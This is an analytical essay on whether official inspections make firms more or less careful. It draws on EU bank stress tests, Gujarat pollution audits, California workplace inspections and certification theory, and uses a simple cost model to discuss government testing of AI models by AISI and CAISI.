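When European supervisors tested the region's large banks in July 2010 and July 2011, they published their method, the pass mark and figures for each bank, whereas Madoff's clients never saw what the SEC's examiners had checked. Despite this openness, some banks that had passed needed a rescue within months of each test.

A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a crisis. The supervisor starts with the bank's capital, the money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It assumes a recession, works out what the bank would earn and lose over two years, and divides what is left by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones:

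capital ratio after stress = (capital + income − losses + other changes) / risk-weighted assets after stress

The bank passes if this ratio is above a chosen minimum. The table follows the official reports on the two tests: *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), by the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), and *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011), by its successor, the European Banking Authority.

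| | July 2010 | July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with published results | 91 | 90 |
| Pass mark | 6% Tier 1 capital | 5% core Tier 1 capital, a stricter measure |
| Banks below it | 7 | 8 |
| Their total shortfall | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Government bonds held for trading | Marked down | Marked down |
| Other government bonds | Not marked down | Provisions based on credit ratings |
| Default by an EU government | Excluded | Excluded |
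| Funding | Liquidity not tested | Borrowing costs more, but lenders stay |

### Allied Irish Banks in 2010

Allied Irish Banks (AIB) passed with a Tier 1 ratio of 6.5%, down from 7.0% at the end of 2009. AIB (2010) published most of the figures needed to retrace the calculation. The other three, in italics, can be calculated from those.

| Step | € million |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital, end of 2009 | 8,542 |
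| Income before loan losses, 2010–2011 | +901 |
| Loan losses | −9,829 |
| Trading losses | −20 |
| Other changes | *+5,711* |
| Capital after the recession | 5,305 |
| Effect of a government debt crisis | *−527* |
| Capital at the end of 2011 | *4,778* |
| Capital needed to pass (6% of 73,771) | 4,426 |
| Surplus | 352 |

The recession alone would have left AIB's capital at minus €406 million. AIB passed because of the "other changes", which the release doesn't itemise. They presumably include tax relief and money that AIB had yet to raise, since The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut* reported that the bank passed on the assumption that it would raise €7.4 billion.

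A fall in risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the capital ratio, also helped AIB pass. These assets were €121.6 billion before the test and €73.8 billion after it, probably because the bank was transferring property loans to a state agency and planned to sell businesses. If they had not fallen, the same capital would have produced a ratio of 3.9%, below even the legal minimum of 4%. This check is crude because some of the losses came from shrinking the bank, but it shows how much the pass depended on the bank's plans.

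CEBS assumed that Irish government bonds would lose 12.8% of their value, but applied this loss only to bonds in a bank's trading book, which it holds to sell. AIB kept all €4,136 million of its Irish government debt in its banking book, which is for assets a bank means to hold. Applying the same loss to that debt would have cost AIB about €529 million, more than its whole surplus.

AIB's main problem was that it had lent far too much against Irish property, not its bond holdings. ForexLive's *New Capital Injections To Give State Majority Stake In All Top Banks* reports that both Irish banks in the test, AIB and Bank of Ireland, revealed large capital shortfalls three months after passing. In November Ireland accepted an €85 billion rescue programme from the EU and the International Monetary Fund. A tougher Irish test in March 2011 found that the country's banks needed another €24 billion.

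Someone who read more than the pass result in July 2010 could have foreseen much of this. AIB disclosed in its own release that the Irish regulator had ordered it in March to find €7.4 billion of new equity by the end of the year, nearly as much as all its Tier 1 capital. A week before the results, Ireland's central bank governor, Patrick Honohan, said publicly that the earlier Irish tests had assumed worse loan losses than the European one (ForexLive's *Says Ireland Budget Deficit Efforts “Broadly On Track”*).

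The Central Bank of Ireland's *Press Releases July-December 2010* (2010) said, accurately but soothingly, that the two banks needed no capital "beyond the requirement set in March 2010". It added that the Irish government was underwriting AIB's share issue. AIB's safety therefore depended on a state that was close to needing a rescue, partly because of its banks. Anglo Irish Bank, one of the worst of these, wasn't tested. CEBS had included each country's largest banks until they covered at least half of its banking sector, and in Ireland two were enough.

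### Dexia in 2011

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent mainly to towns and governments, did much better. Its core Tier 1 ratio fell from 12.1% to 10.4% under stress, more than twice the pass mark. BNP Paribas's ratio under stress was 7.9%, according to the European Banking Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* (2011). Dexia's *Résultat du stress test 2011 à l’échelon de l’Union européenne* (2011) called the assumptions very prudent, particularly those about government debt and the cost of funding.

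In October the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments broke up Dexia. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and the three states agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group.

The treatment of government bonds is again the most obvious possible explanation for Dexia's pass. Dexia had a net €56 billion of exposure to governments, but only about €0.5 billion of that was in the trading book, so the assumed fall in bond prices cost it just €4 million over two years. For the banking book, supervisors now required banks to set aside provisions based on credit ratings, on which investors had relied too heavily before 2008. For the lowest-rated bonds, supervisors assumed a 36% chance of default and a 40% loss in a default, which implies provisions of about 15%.

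The 15 per cent loss assumed on Greek debt was too low. By late October, euro-area leaders had agreed with private lenders to halve the face value of Greek bonds. But a Greek default on its own would not have made Dexia fail the test. Dexia had €3.5 billion of Greek government debt, so losing half of that would have cost it about €1.7 billion, and it had passed with €7.9 billion to spare.

An inconspicuous adjustment of €9,369 million in the same tables matters more. Dexia held many bonds as "available for sale". Banks report the market value of such bonds in their accounts, but national rules often let them ignore it when they calculate capital. The adjustment apparently added back to Dexia's capital the losses on these assets that it had not yet realised by selling. Without the adjustment, Dexia's ratio would have been about 5.4% before any stress and 4.0% afterwards, so it would have failed.

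Ignoring those losses makes sense if a bank can wait until its bonds mature and the borrowers repay. Dexia would have had to wait a long time, because about €12 billion of its €15 billion in Italian government debt was in the longest maturity band in the table. It had financed much of its long-term lending with short-term loans, so it could wait only as long as other institutions kept lending to it. The supervisors assumed that they would keep lending at higher rates, with Dexia's funding cost rising from 207 to 472 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In reality lenders withdrew, and the unrealised losses began to matter. I think the funding assumption did the most to hide the danger, because ignoring the losses was reasonable only if Dexia could keep borrowing.

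The supervisors knew about this gap. The European Banking Authority warned that its assessment of banks' direct holdings of government debt left out second-order effects, such as funding problems across many banks, and that these "may be more significant". It said it had not tested a government default because the EU had committed to preventing one. Public bodies could hardly run a test that assumed their own governments' policy would fail. AISI and CAISI may face similar pressure if a realistic test would contradict their governments' policy.

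### The American exercise of 2009

American regulators had shown in the spring of 2009 that a stress test could help end a panic. They tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and estimated that the group could lose about $600 billion over two years. In May they published the estimates for each bank, broken down by type of loan, and told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. The Treasury had promised to supply it if private investors wouldn't.

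The Europeans also published losses for each bank, though in less detail in 2010. The greater difference was that the Americans had money ready for weak banks, so they could tell a bank it was short of capital without starting a run on it. European supervisors had to rely on national governments, some of which could barely borrow themselves, so a harsh result for AIB would have raised the question of who would pay. The comparison isn't quite fair, because American markets had begun to recover before the results came out and would probably have kept recovering after a weaker test.

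*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) examined whether investors learned anything from the American stress test results. It used an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. It found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than expected did worse.

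So investors had done their own research and still learned something from the official test. But the study covers only 19 banks and a few days around each announcement. It can't show whether investors did less research afterwards because they expected the government to do it for them.

### Costs and benefits of publishing results

Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, accept that publication has benefits. Investors can charge risky banks more for money, which gives banks a reason to be careful, and outsiders can hold supervisors to account. But they identify four possible costs:

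- Banks insure one another against bad luck by lending to each other, and this becomes harder once everyone knows which of them are weak.
- Bank managers may choose investments that look good in the test over better ones.
- Lenders may overreact to a bad result because each expects the others to run.
- Investors may stop gathering information of their own.

The last is crowding out. Investors study a bank's loans hoping to profit from something others have missed. If the supervisor is about to publish the same information, the research no longer pays. This does little harm if the supervisor looks at everything, but fewer people are left to notice anything it leaves out. Supervisors also watch share and bond prices for signs of trouble, and those prices contain less information when fewer investors do research.

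*Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) tested this prediction directly, using the annual American tests that followed the 2009 exercise. It found that share prices and trading volumes moved more than usual when the results came out, and found no evidence that publication had reduced private incentives to produce information about the tested banks. This is evidence against crowding out, at least where supervisors publish a lot. It is weaker evidence about tests that produce only a pass or a fail, and weaker still about assessments under the unpublished US framework for AI models.

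In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) use a mathematical model to study how much a supervisor should reveal. The following example illustrates their reasoning with invented numbers. Ten banks each need to raise €1 million by selling an asset. Six have an asset worth €1.2 million, and four have one worth €0.5 million. Only the supervisor knows which banks have which asset.

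If the supervisor reveals nothing, buyers offer the average value, €0.92 million, and none of the ten banks raises enough. If it reveals everything, only the six strong banks raise enough. It can do better by passing the six strong banks and two of the weak ones. The average asset in that group is worth €1.025 million, so all eight raise enough. With eight strong banks and two weak ones, the overall average would be €1.06 million, and the best policy would be to reveal nothing. The answer is more complicated if banks know their own quality, because a strong bank may refuse to sell at an average price.

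A vague pass is therefore not always deceptive. The buyers in this example know that a quarter of the banks that passed are weak, and they pay accordingly, so the weak banks gain no unearned reputation. But this requires the supervisor to know which banks are weak, and buyers to know its rule for passing them. Neither condition held very well in Europe, and people who read that a government has tested an AI model usually don't know its rule for passing models either.

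This theory about partial disclosure is mostly untested. A proper test would require supervisors to disclose different amounts of information about similar banks, and they have good reasons not to try that during a crisis.

### Whether investors watched less closely

The July 2010 results calmed markets slightly. European bank shares rose by 2% on the first trading day afterwards, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *EU bank stress tests*. The cost of insuring against a bank's default fell by 10 to 15 basis points. Bank shares had also outperformed the market in the preceding weeks, possibly because investors expected good news.

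Within days, The Global Treasurer's *EU Bank Stress Tests Receive Mixed Response from Industry* (2010) reported that many critics thought the tests too easy. The critics had a point, because CEBS's adverse scenario had EU output shrinking by only 0.4% in 2011, after an actual fall of 4.2% in 2009. CEBS itself warned that the outcome "should not be seen as a reason for complacency". Yields on ten-year Irish government bonds rose from a little over 5% in late July to above 8% in November, so the passes for two Irish banks evidently did not keep investors from worrying about Ireland. When the rescue came, the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010) reported doubts about whether the July tests had been thorough enough.

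The tests may have increased scrutiny of the banks. According to BIS, market participants welcomed the consistent data on each bank's holdings of government bonds, whatever they thought of the test. Anyone could use those figures to work out the effect of a bigger fall in bond prices. In 2011 the supervisors published more detail and said they wanted market participants to be able to run other scenarios. In *Supervisors as Information Producers*, Petrella and Resti (2013) found that investors had not anticipated the 2011 results and treated them as informative.

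The prospect of the 2011 test also left banks better capitalised, and perhaps more careful. Supervisors had agreed to count capital raised by the end of April, and banks raised about €50 billion in the first four months of the year. If the test had used only their balance sheets from the end of 2010, 20 banks would have failed instead of eight.

Dexia is the bank that the test most plausibly protected from scrutiny. The National Bank of Belgium wrote in its July *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* that the test's assumptions and methodology were "intended to restore confidence in the resilience of the banks tested". In October the Financial Times recalled that Dexia had emerged as "one of the safest banks in Europe" (quoted in Better Markets' *Dexia poses setback for EBA stress tests*, 2011). Yet Dexia's shares roughly halved between the July results and the first days of October, and lenders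 were leaving. Some investors may have stayed longer because of the test, but share prices don't show which ones. On the whole, the European tests failed to calm investors.

The results more clearly affected which banks officials looked at next. The European Banking Authority asked national supervisors to demand more capital from banks below 5%, and to take steps with banks just above 5% that held a lot of troubled government debt. Dexia held a lot of this debt, but its result of 10.4% kept it out of both groups. Belgian and French supervisors may have been pressing Dexia privately anyway, since it had already sped up its asset sales under a plan from May.

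Banks continued to treat a pass as good publicity. In December 2011, European supervisors set a new target of 9% core Tier 1 capital and required an extra buffer against losses on government debt. Dexia Bank Belgium, which had been separated from Dexia two months earlier, announced that it "passes the test", but explained further down in the announcement that it had not been in the sample (Dexia Bank Belgium, 2011).

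## Whether being inspected makes firms more or less careful

A firm that expects an inspection may fix problems beforehand. European banks, for example, raised about €50 billion in the first four months of 2011, before a stress test that some of them would otherwise have failed. But a firm may also spend less on looking for its own mistakes, because the inspector will find some of them anyway. Which reaction is stronger depends largely on how much it would hurt the firm if the inspector found something.

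### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a new AI model has a dangerous flaw with chance *h*. The developer decides how hard to look for it. To catch the flaw with chance *e*, it has to spend *ce*²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A government tester then catches whatever the developer missed with chance *g*. A flaw that nobody catches costs the developer *L*, through lost customers, lawsuits and repairs. A flaw that the tester catches costs the developer *P*, which might take the form of a delayed launch or an embarrassing report. The developer's expected cost is:

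*ce*²/2 + *h*(1 − *e*)[(1 − *g*)*L* + *gP*]

The first term is the cost of searching. The second is the chance that a flaw exists and gets past the developer, multiplied by the average cost of such a flaw. Raising *e* slightly adds to the first term at the rate *ce* and reduces the second at the rate *h*[(1 − *g*)*L* + *gP*]. The developer does best where the two rates are equal, which gives:

*e* = *h*[(1 − *g*)*L* + *gP*] / *c*

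The chance that a flaw reaches the public is *h*(1 − *e*)(1 − *g*). The table uses *h* = 0.1 throughout.

| Case | *c* | *g* | *L* | *P* | Developer's effort *e* | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20 | 0 | 100 | – | 0.5 | 5% |
| Test, no penalty | 20 | 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | 4.2% |
| Test with a penalty | 20 | 0.4 | 100 | 150 | 0.6 | 2.4% |
| Test, no penalty, smaller loss | 20 | 0.4 | 60 | 0 | 0.18 | 4.9% |
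| No test, cheaper search | 12.5 | 0 | 100 | – | 0.8 | 2% |
| Test, no penalty, cheaper search | 12.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 0.56 | 3.1% |

In the second row, the test would have cut the chance of harm from 5% to 3% if the developer had kept working as hard as before. Because the developer makes less effort, the chance falls only to 4.2%.

In the last two rows, the test makes the public less safe. The developer would have caught 80% of flaws without the test, but instead leaves part of the job to a tester who catches only 30% of what is left. The tester would have to catch more than 75% of what is left for the test to make the public safer. When *P* is zero, a test increases harm if the untested developer would have caught more than 1/(2 − *g*) of the flaws, so a weak test does the most harm when the developer would otherwise have been careful.

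Testing raises the developer's effort when *P* is larger than *L*. When the test catches a flaw, the developer loses *P* instead of *L*, so if *P* is smaller, the developer has less to lose by missing one. The public can still gain from the test if *P* is somewhat smaller than *L*. In the last row, a *P* of about 64 would be enough to bring the chance of harm back down to 2%, even though the developer would still put in less effort than without the test.

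In the fourth row, the test also lowers *L*, because customers or journalists are more forgiving of a developer whose model the government has examined. Laws can have the same effect. The chance of harm is then 4.9%, so the test has barely reduced it.

*L* includes only the developer's own loss. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on strangers, and the developer might bear little of it. Such a developer would not have searched very hard even without the test, so the test can displace little effort, and even a modest *P* is larger than *L*. Moral hazard is a greater danger for flaws that would badly hurt the developer itself, such as a fault that drives away business customers.

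Voluntary testing raises another problem, because a developer in this illustration that cared only about its own costs would volunteer only for tests that made it less careful. With *c* = 20, its total expected cost is 7.5 without a test, 5.1 with the penalty-free test and 8.4 with the test that has a penalty of 150. Testing lowers the developer's total expected cost exactly when *P* is smaller than *L*, which is also when testing makes it less careful.

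A government can solve this by making the test compulsory, or by offering the developer a reward worth at least 0.9 (8.4 minus 7.5) for taking part. That reward could be legitimation, since a developer might accept a harsh test because its release becomes easier to defend afterwards. This works only if the test doesn't also protect the developer from the consequences of a flaw that the testers missed, because that protection would lower *L*.

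The illustration assumes that the developer knows *g* and *P*, cares only about costs and learns nothing from the tester. Real developers do learn from testers. Anthropic redesigned its jailbreak filters after government testers broke them, and what its engineers learned may have made later flaws easier to find, which would mean a lower *c*. We therefore can't tell from the algebra how real firms respond.

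### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so presumably many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The changes came as a package:

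- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more, up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

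The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had engineers repeat some of the measurements there too, to check the ordinary audits. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits, often giving values just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention.

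The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

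The regulator's penalties probably explain why the average improved so much more than compliance did. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they were more than ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest auditor, and nearly all the improvement came from them. In the terms of the illustration, a higher *g* increased effort where *P* was large but barely did where *P* was small.

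This is good evidence that honest inspection with serious penalties makes firms more careful, but the experiment could hardly have detected moral hazard. A plant loses almost nothing when its pollution goes unnoticed, because the harm falls on its neighbours. Its *L* is therefore close to zero, and almost any penalty is larger. AI developers stand to lose much more from a flaw that nobody catches. The experiment also had no unaudited group, so it could only compare honest audits with dishonest ones.

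Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment in the same state, in which the regulator doubled the rate at which its own staff inspected some plants, chosen at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, the research network that worked on the project. The consequences for plants mostly didn't increase with the inspections, and the plants that received extra visits complied only slightly more.

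The researchers suspect that the extra visits were poorly targeted. Inspectors who choose their own visits tend to go to plants they have reason to suspect, while the random visits mostly reached plants that were not polluting enough for the regulator to punish. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection. The result fits the illustration, in which raising *g* does little for effort when *P* is small. But the extra visits did not make the plants noticeably more careless.

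AISI avoids the worst feature of the old Gujarat system because taxpayers, rather than developers, pay it. But developers still decide whether to give it a model. The private firms that test AI models are closer to the old auditors, because the company they examine usually chooses them and may not invite them back. Something like the repeat measurements might help with both. A second team would repeat a random fifth of all tests, and the first team would not know in advance which ones.

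### Workplace inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that had not been chosen. Each pair came from the same industry and part of the state.

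They counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often make a firm keep better records, so its log can show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace has become safer.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business, though their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8% or a rise of nearly 9%.

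Levine described the study as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" for this kind of question. But the US Department of Labor's review classed the design as nonexperimental, because the researchers did not know the full list of firms the regulator had drawn from and had to construct the comparison group themselves. It rated the evidence as moderate. I think the department is right about the design, but the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely.

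A later study by the same team gives more reason for caution. The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had used a lottery to decide which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect, so this time there was a proper control group. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that among 13,251 workplaces, those selected by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect.

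The figure is small partly because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. OSHA never visited about 20% of the workplaces that the lottery selected, and it visited 24% of the others within three years. In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. That estimate covers a longer period and presumably adjusts for the workplaces where inspections did not follow the lottery. The 3% figure is safer because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance. They also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better, which agrees with the second Gujarat experiment.

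These studies are closer to an AI developer's situation than the pollution audits are. Employers bear part of the cost of workplace injuries, through insurance and lost production, so their *L* is well above zero. If many managers had concluded after a visit that the government had found the hazards and the firm could relax, injuries would have risen or stayed the same.

These findings cover the response to a visit that has already happened, but the developer in the illustration knows a test is coming. As Levine told Congress, the method does not capture how the threat of an inspection affects other workplaces. A visit also tells managers about hazards they had overlooked, so some of the improvement may have come from information rather than fear of a penalty. A developer can learn from a tester in the same way, which is a reason to expect some benefit from AI testing even when a developer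 that does badly faces no consequences.

### How little a certifier may choose to reveal

The Gujarat auditors and the workplace inspectors reported to a regulator that could act on what it read. AI testers mostly depend on other people reacting to their results, which is possible only if the testers publish them. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that in a range of cases, a certifier that has no competitors and can choose how much to reveal does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

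An invented example shows why. Many sellers each have one item for sale. The items' values are spread evenly from €0 to €100, and only the seller knows what each item is worth. Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate is hiding that the item is worthless, so they pay nothing for it.

If the certifier publishes the exact value of every item, a seller will pay the certifier's fee only if the item is worth more than the fee. The certifier earns most by charging €50. The half of sellers with the more valuable items pay it, so the certifier earns an average of €25 per seller in the market.

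Now suppose the certifier publishes only that it has examined an item. Buyers know that certified items are worth €50 on average, so they offer €50. The certifier can charge just under €50, and every seller pays because they would otherwise get nothing. The certifier earns almost twice as much by revealing nothing about the items. If some items were dangerous and worth less than nothing, it would turn those away and certify all the rest alike.

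As in the earlier example of the ten banks, nobody is deceived, but a seller with a €100 item ends up with the same few cents as a seller with a worthless one. If sellers could improve their items by taking more care, they would have no reason to. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that Lizzeri took quality as given, and that a certifier has to reveal something to give producers an incentive to invest in quality. In *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), the seller chooses the quality. Products are then better with a certifier than without one, but still worse than if buyers could see the quality for themselves.

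Real certifiers often behave much as Lizzeri predicted. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods, typically keeps exact results confidential and publishes only a pass, according to *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report their findings. The American government runs two energy labels that differ in a similar way. The voluntary one, Energy Star, shows only that a product meets a standard, while the one required on large appliances shows actual energy use. A manufacturer with a mediocre refrigerator will volunteer for a pass, but it will publish an unflattering number only if the law requires it.

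Neither AISI nor CAISI charges developers, so the calculation about profits doesn't apply to them directly. But both need developers to hand over their models, and developers will do this more readily if the public learns only that a test took place. An institute that measured its success by the number of models it tested would have an incentive to disclose as little as Lizzeri's certifier. CAISI's silence since June 2026 looks similar from outside, but the White House imposed it.

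Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. A seller with an excellent item loses out when buyers pay an average price, so it will prefer a certifier that shows how good the item is. Once the best sellers switch, the average price for the rest falls, and the next best have a reason to switch too. Something similar could happen in AI if a developer with unusually strong safeguards invited the tester that publishes the most. This would require several capable testers with access to the same models. The White House's request to hold models back from AISI made that less likely.

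### What a bad result has cost an AI developer

The result in the illustration depends on whether *P* is larger than *L*. As far as the public record shows, developers have lost little when a government tester found something wrong. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, despite unfavourable findings by government testers. OpenAI and Anthropic spent engineers' time fixing weaknesses that AISI had found, which counts towards *P* but is probably a small loss compared with a serious accident.

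The 18 days Fable 5 spent off the market were by far the most visible loss. But that loss followed a report from Amazon on a model that customers were already using, so it belongs to *L* in the illustration. It gave developers a reason to search harder before release, whether or not a government would also test the model.

The strength of this reason depends on why the government acted. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI and its evaluations had little effect on the decision, though CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. The article attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. A penalty makes a developer more careful only if being careful makes the penalty less likely. If a recall depends mainly on who has influence with the president, a developer might reduce its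 risk more by hiring lobbyists than by hiring testers.

The two-week preview of GPT-5.6 is a better candidate for *P*, because the government delayed the general release. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral there too, and there is no public evidence that a test result caused the delay. The article adds that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to CAISI. It also notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. American testers may have found nothing, or they may have reported what they found privately. Either way, there is no public evidence that a bad result from American testers hurt these developers.

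Publicity is the main penalty that an institute without legal powers can impose. The White House told CAISI to stop publishing while the government carried out the president's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Until it does, a developer that does badly in an American test need not fear a published report.

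The order could in principle have raised *P* in another way. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that developers might have to change their release plans if they feared that national security officials would consider a model risky and delay its release. The order gives officials no power to forbid a release, but a company that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill, might not want to release a model over their objections.

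Outsiders can't easily find out more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary framework. In September it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents. Developers may know much better than the public what would happen to them after a bad result, and their effort depends on what they know. A secret penalty could therefore make them more careful, but outsiders couldn't check whether it did.

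Developers can also avoid any penalty by not submitting a model. Kelly describes Anthropic's reported plan to withhold new models from AISI in September 2026 as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit one. There is no evidence that Anthropic was avoiding a bad result. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, yet about three in ten of the plants in the audit experiment submitted nothing in a given year. The researchers thought that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. Failure to submit should be at least as common where there is no penalty for it.

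On this evidence, *P* has so far been well below *L* for the leading developers. If they behaved like the developer in the illustration, government testing would have made them somewhat less careful.

### Developers' own testing effort

Nobody seems to have measured whether government testing makes developers less careful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that assessment by outsiders instead gives them an incentive to make their models safer. It predicts a "race to the top" that rewards responsible companies if companies are open about their risks and third parties verify what they say. This prediction is plausible, but the report offers no measurements of developers' effort to support it. It also depends on customers being able to tell a good result from a bad one, so it applies much better to AISI's published findings than to a classified American assessment.

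The large developers have expanded their internal testing, which is also some indirect evidence against moral hazard, but they had more and more to lose from a public failure. In the illustration, raising *L* from 100 to 200 would double the effort of a developer facing the penalty-free test, from 0.3 to 0.6. An observer who saw the developer work harder every year could easily conclude that testing does no damage, even though the developer would have worked harder still without the test.

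Counting the flawed models that reach an institute would not show whether testing makes developers less careful either, because institutes test too few models. In the illustration with *c* = 20, the share of models that still have a flaw when they reach the tester rises from 5% to 7% when the developer takes less care. A researcher would need about 2,200 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but CAISI had completed only a little more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

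A more practical study would measure how much effort developers put into their own testing. Developers could disclose how many staff days they spent attacking each model before giving it to an outsider, and how many serious faults they had found. The institutes could record how long their own testers took to find the first serious fault. If that time fell after a developer began to expect government tests, the developer might be testing less carefully, but the institute's testers might also have improved. Giving the same testers an older model from time to time would help separate these explanations.

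Comparing developers that volunteer for testing with those that don't would be misleading. Levine illustrated the problem to Congress with a federal programme for employers with good safety practices. Its members have injury rates far below the average for their industries, but a low injury rate is a condition of joining, so the comparison doesn't show that the programme made anyone safer. Careful AI developers may likewise be more willing to let a government in. The comparison can also be biased in the opposite direction, because firms with something to hide may want a certificate most, which economists call adverse selection. A government could avoid both problems by copying the Californian lottery and choosing at random which submitted models get a thorough test and which get a light one. Developers would have to know their chances in advance, because it is the expectation of a test that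 might make them careless.

A developer's effort also depends on what happens when it finds a flaw itself. The illustration assumes that the developer loses nothing by finding one, but a real developer may have to delay its launch or create a record that a regulator could later use against it. If the developer loses an amount *S* for each flaw it finds, the formula becomes *e* = *h*[(1 − *g*)*L* + *gP* − *S*] / *c*. With the penalty-free test, effort is 0.2 when *S* is 20, compared with 0.3 when *S* is zero.

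The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues describe for audited companies would reduce *S*. They are modelled on rules that can reduce or waive a firm's penalty if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exceptions for some serious cases and for bad faith. Unlike a larger *P*, a smaller *S* would make developers more willing to take part in testing. The safe harbour would have to cover only the flaws that a developer finds and fixes, because protection for flaws it misses would lower *L* and give it less reason to look for them.

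## When official review protects a maker from lawsuits

An injured person who sues a company can force it to hand over internal documents and its staff to answer questions under oath, even if no regulator has reviewed the product. But American law sometimes protects a maker from such suits because officials have reviewed its product, and that protection also gives the maker less reason to look for flaws.

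The most complete protection is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Most injury claims in the United States, including negligence claims, arise under state law. If a federal agency has decided how a company must make a product, a court can dismiss the state claim without asking whether the company was careful.

States can also protect makers. Under a compliance defence, a maker wins by proving that it met an official standard. Under a presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes that the maker was careful until the injured person produces evidence that it wasn't. Without such a rule, American courts generally let a jury treat compliance as evidence of care, but the jury may still decide that the standard was too low.

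### A pacemaker, a catheter and a nausea drug

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In two cases against the same company, the Supreme Court considered whether a jury's verdict against a maker could count as such a requirement, and reached opposite results.

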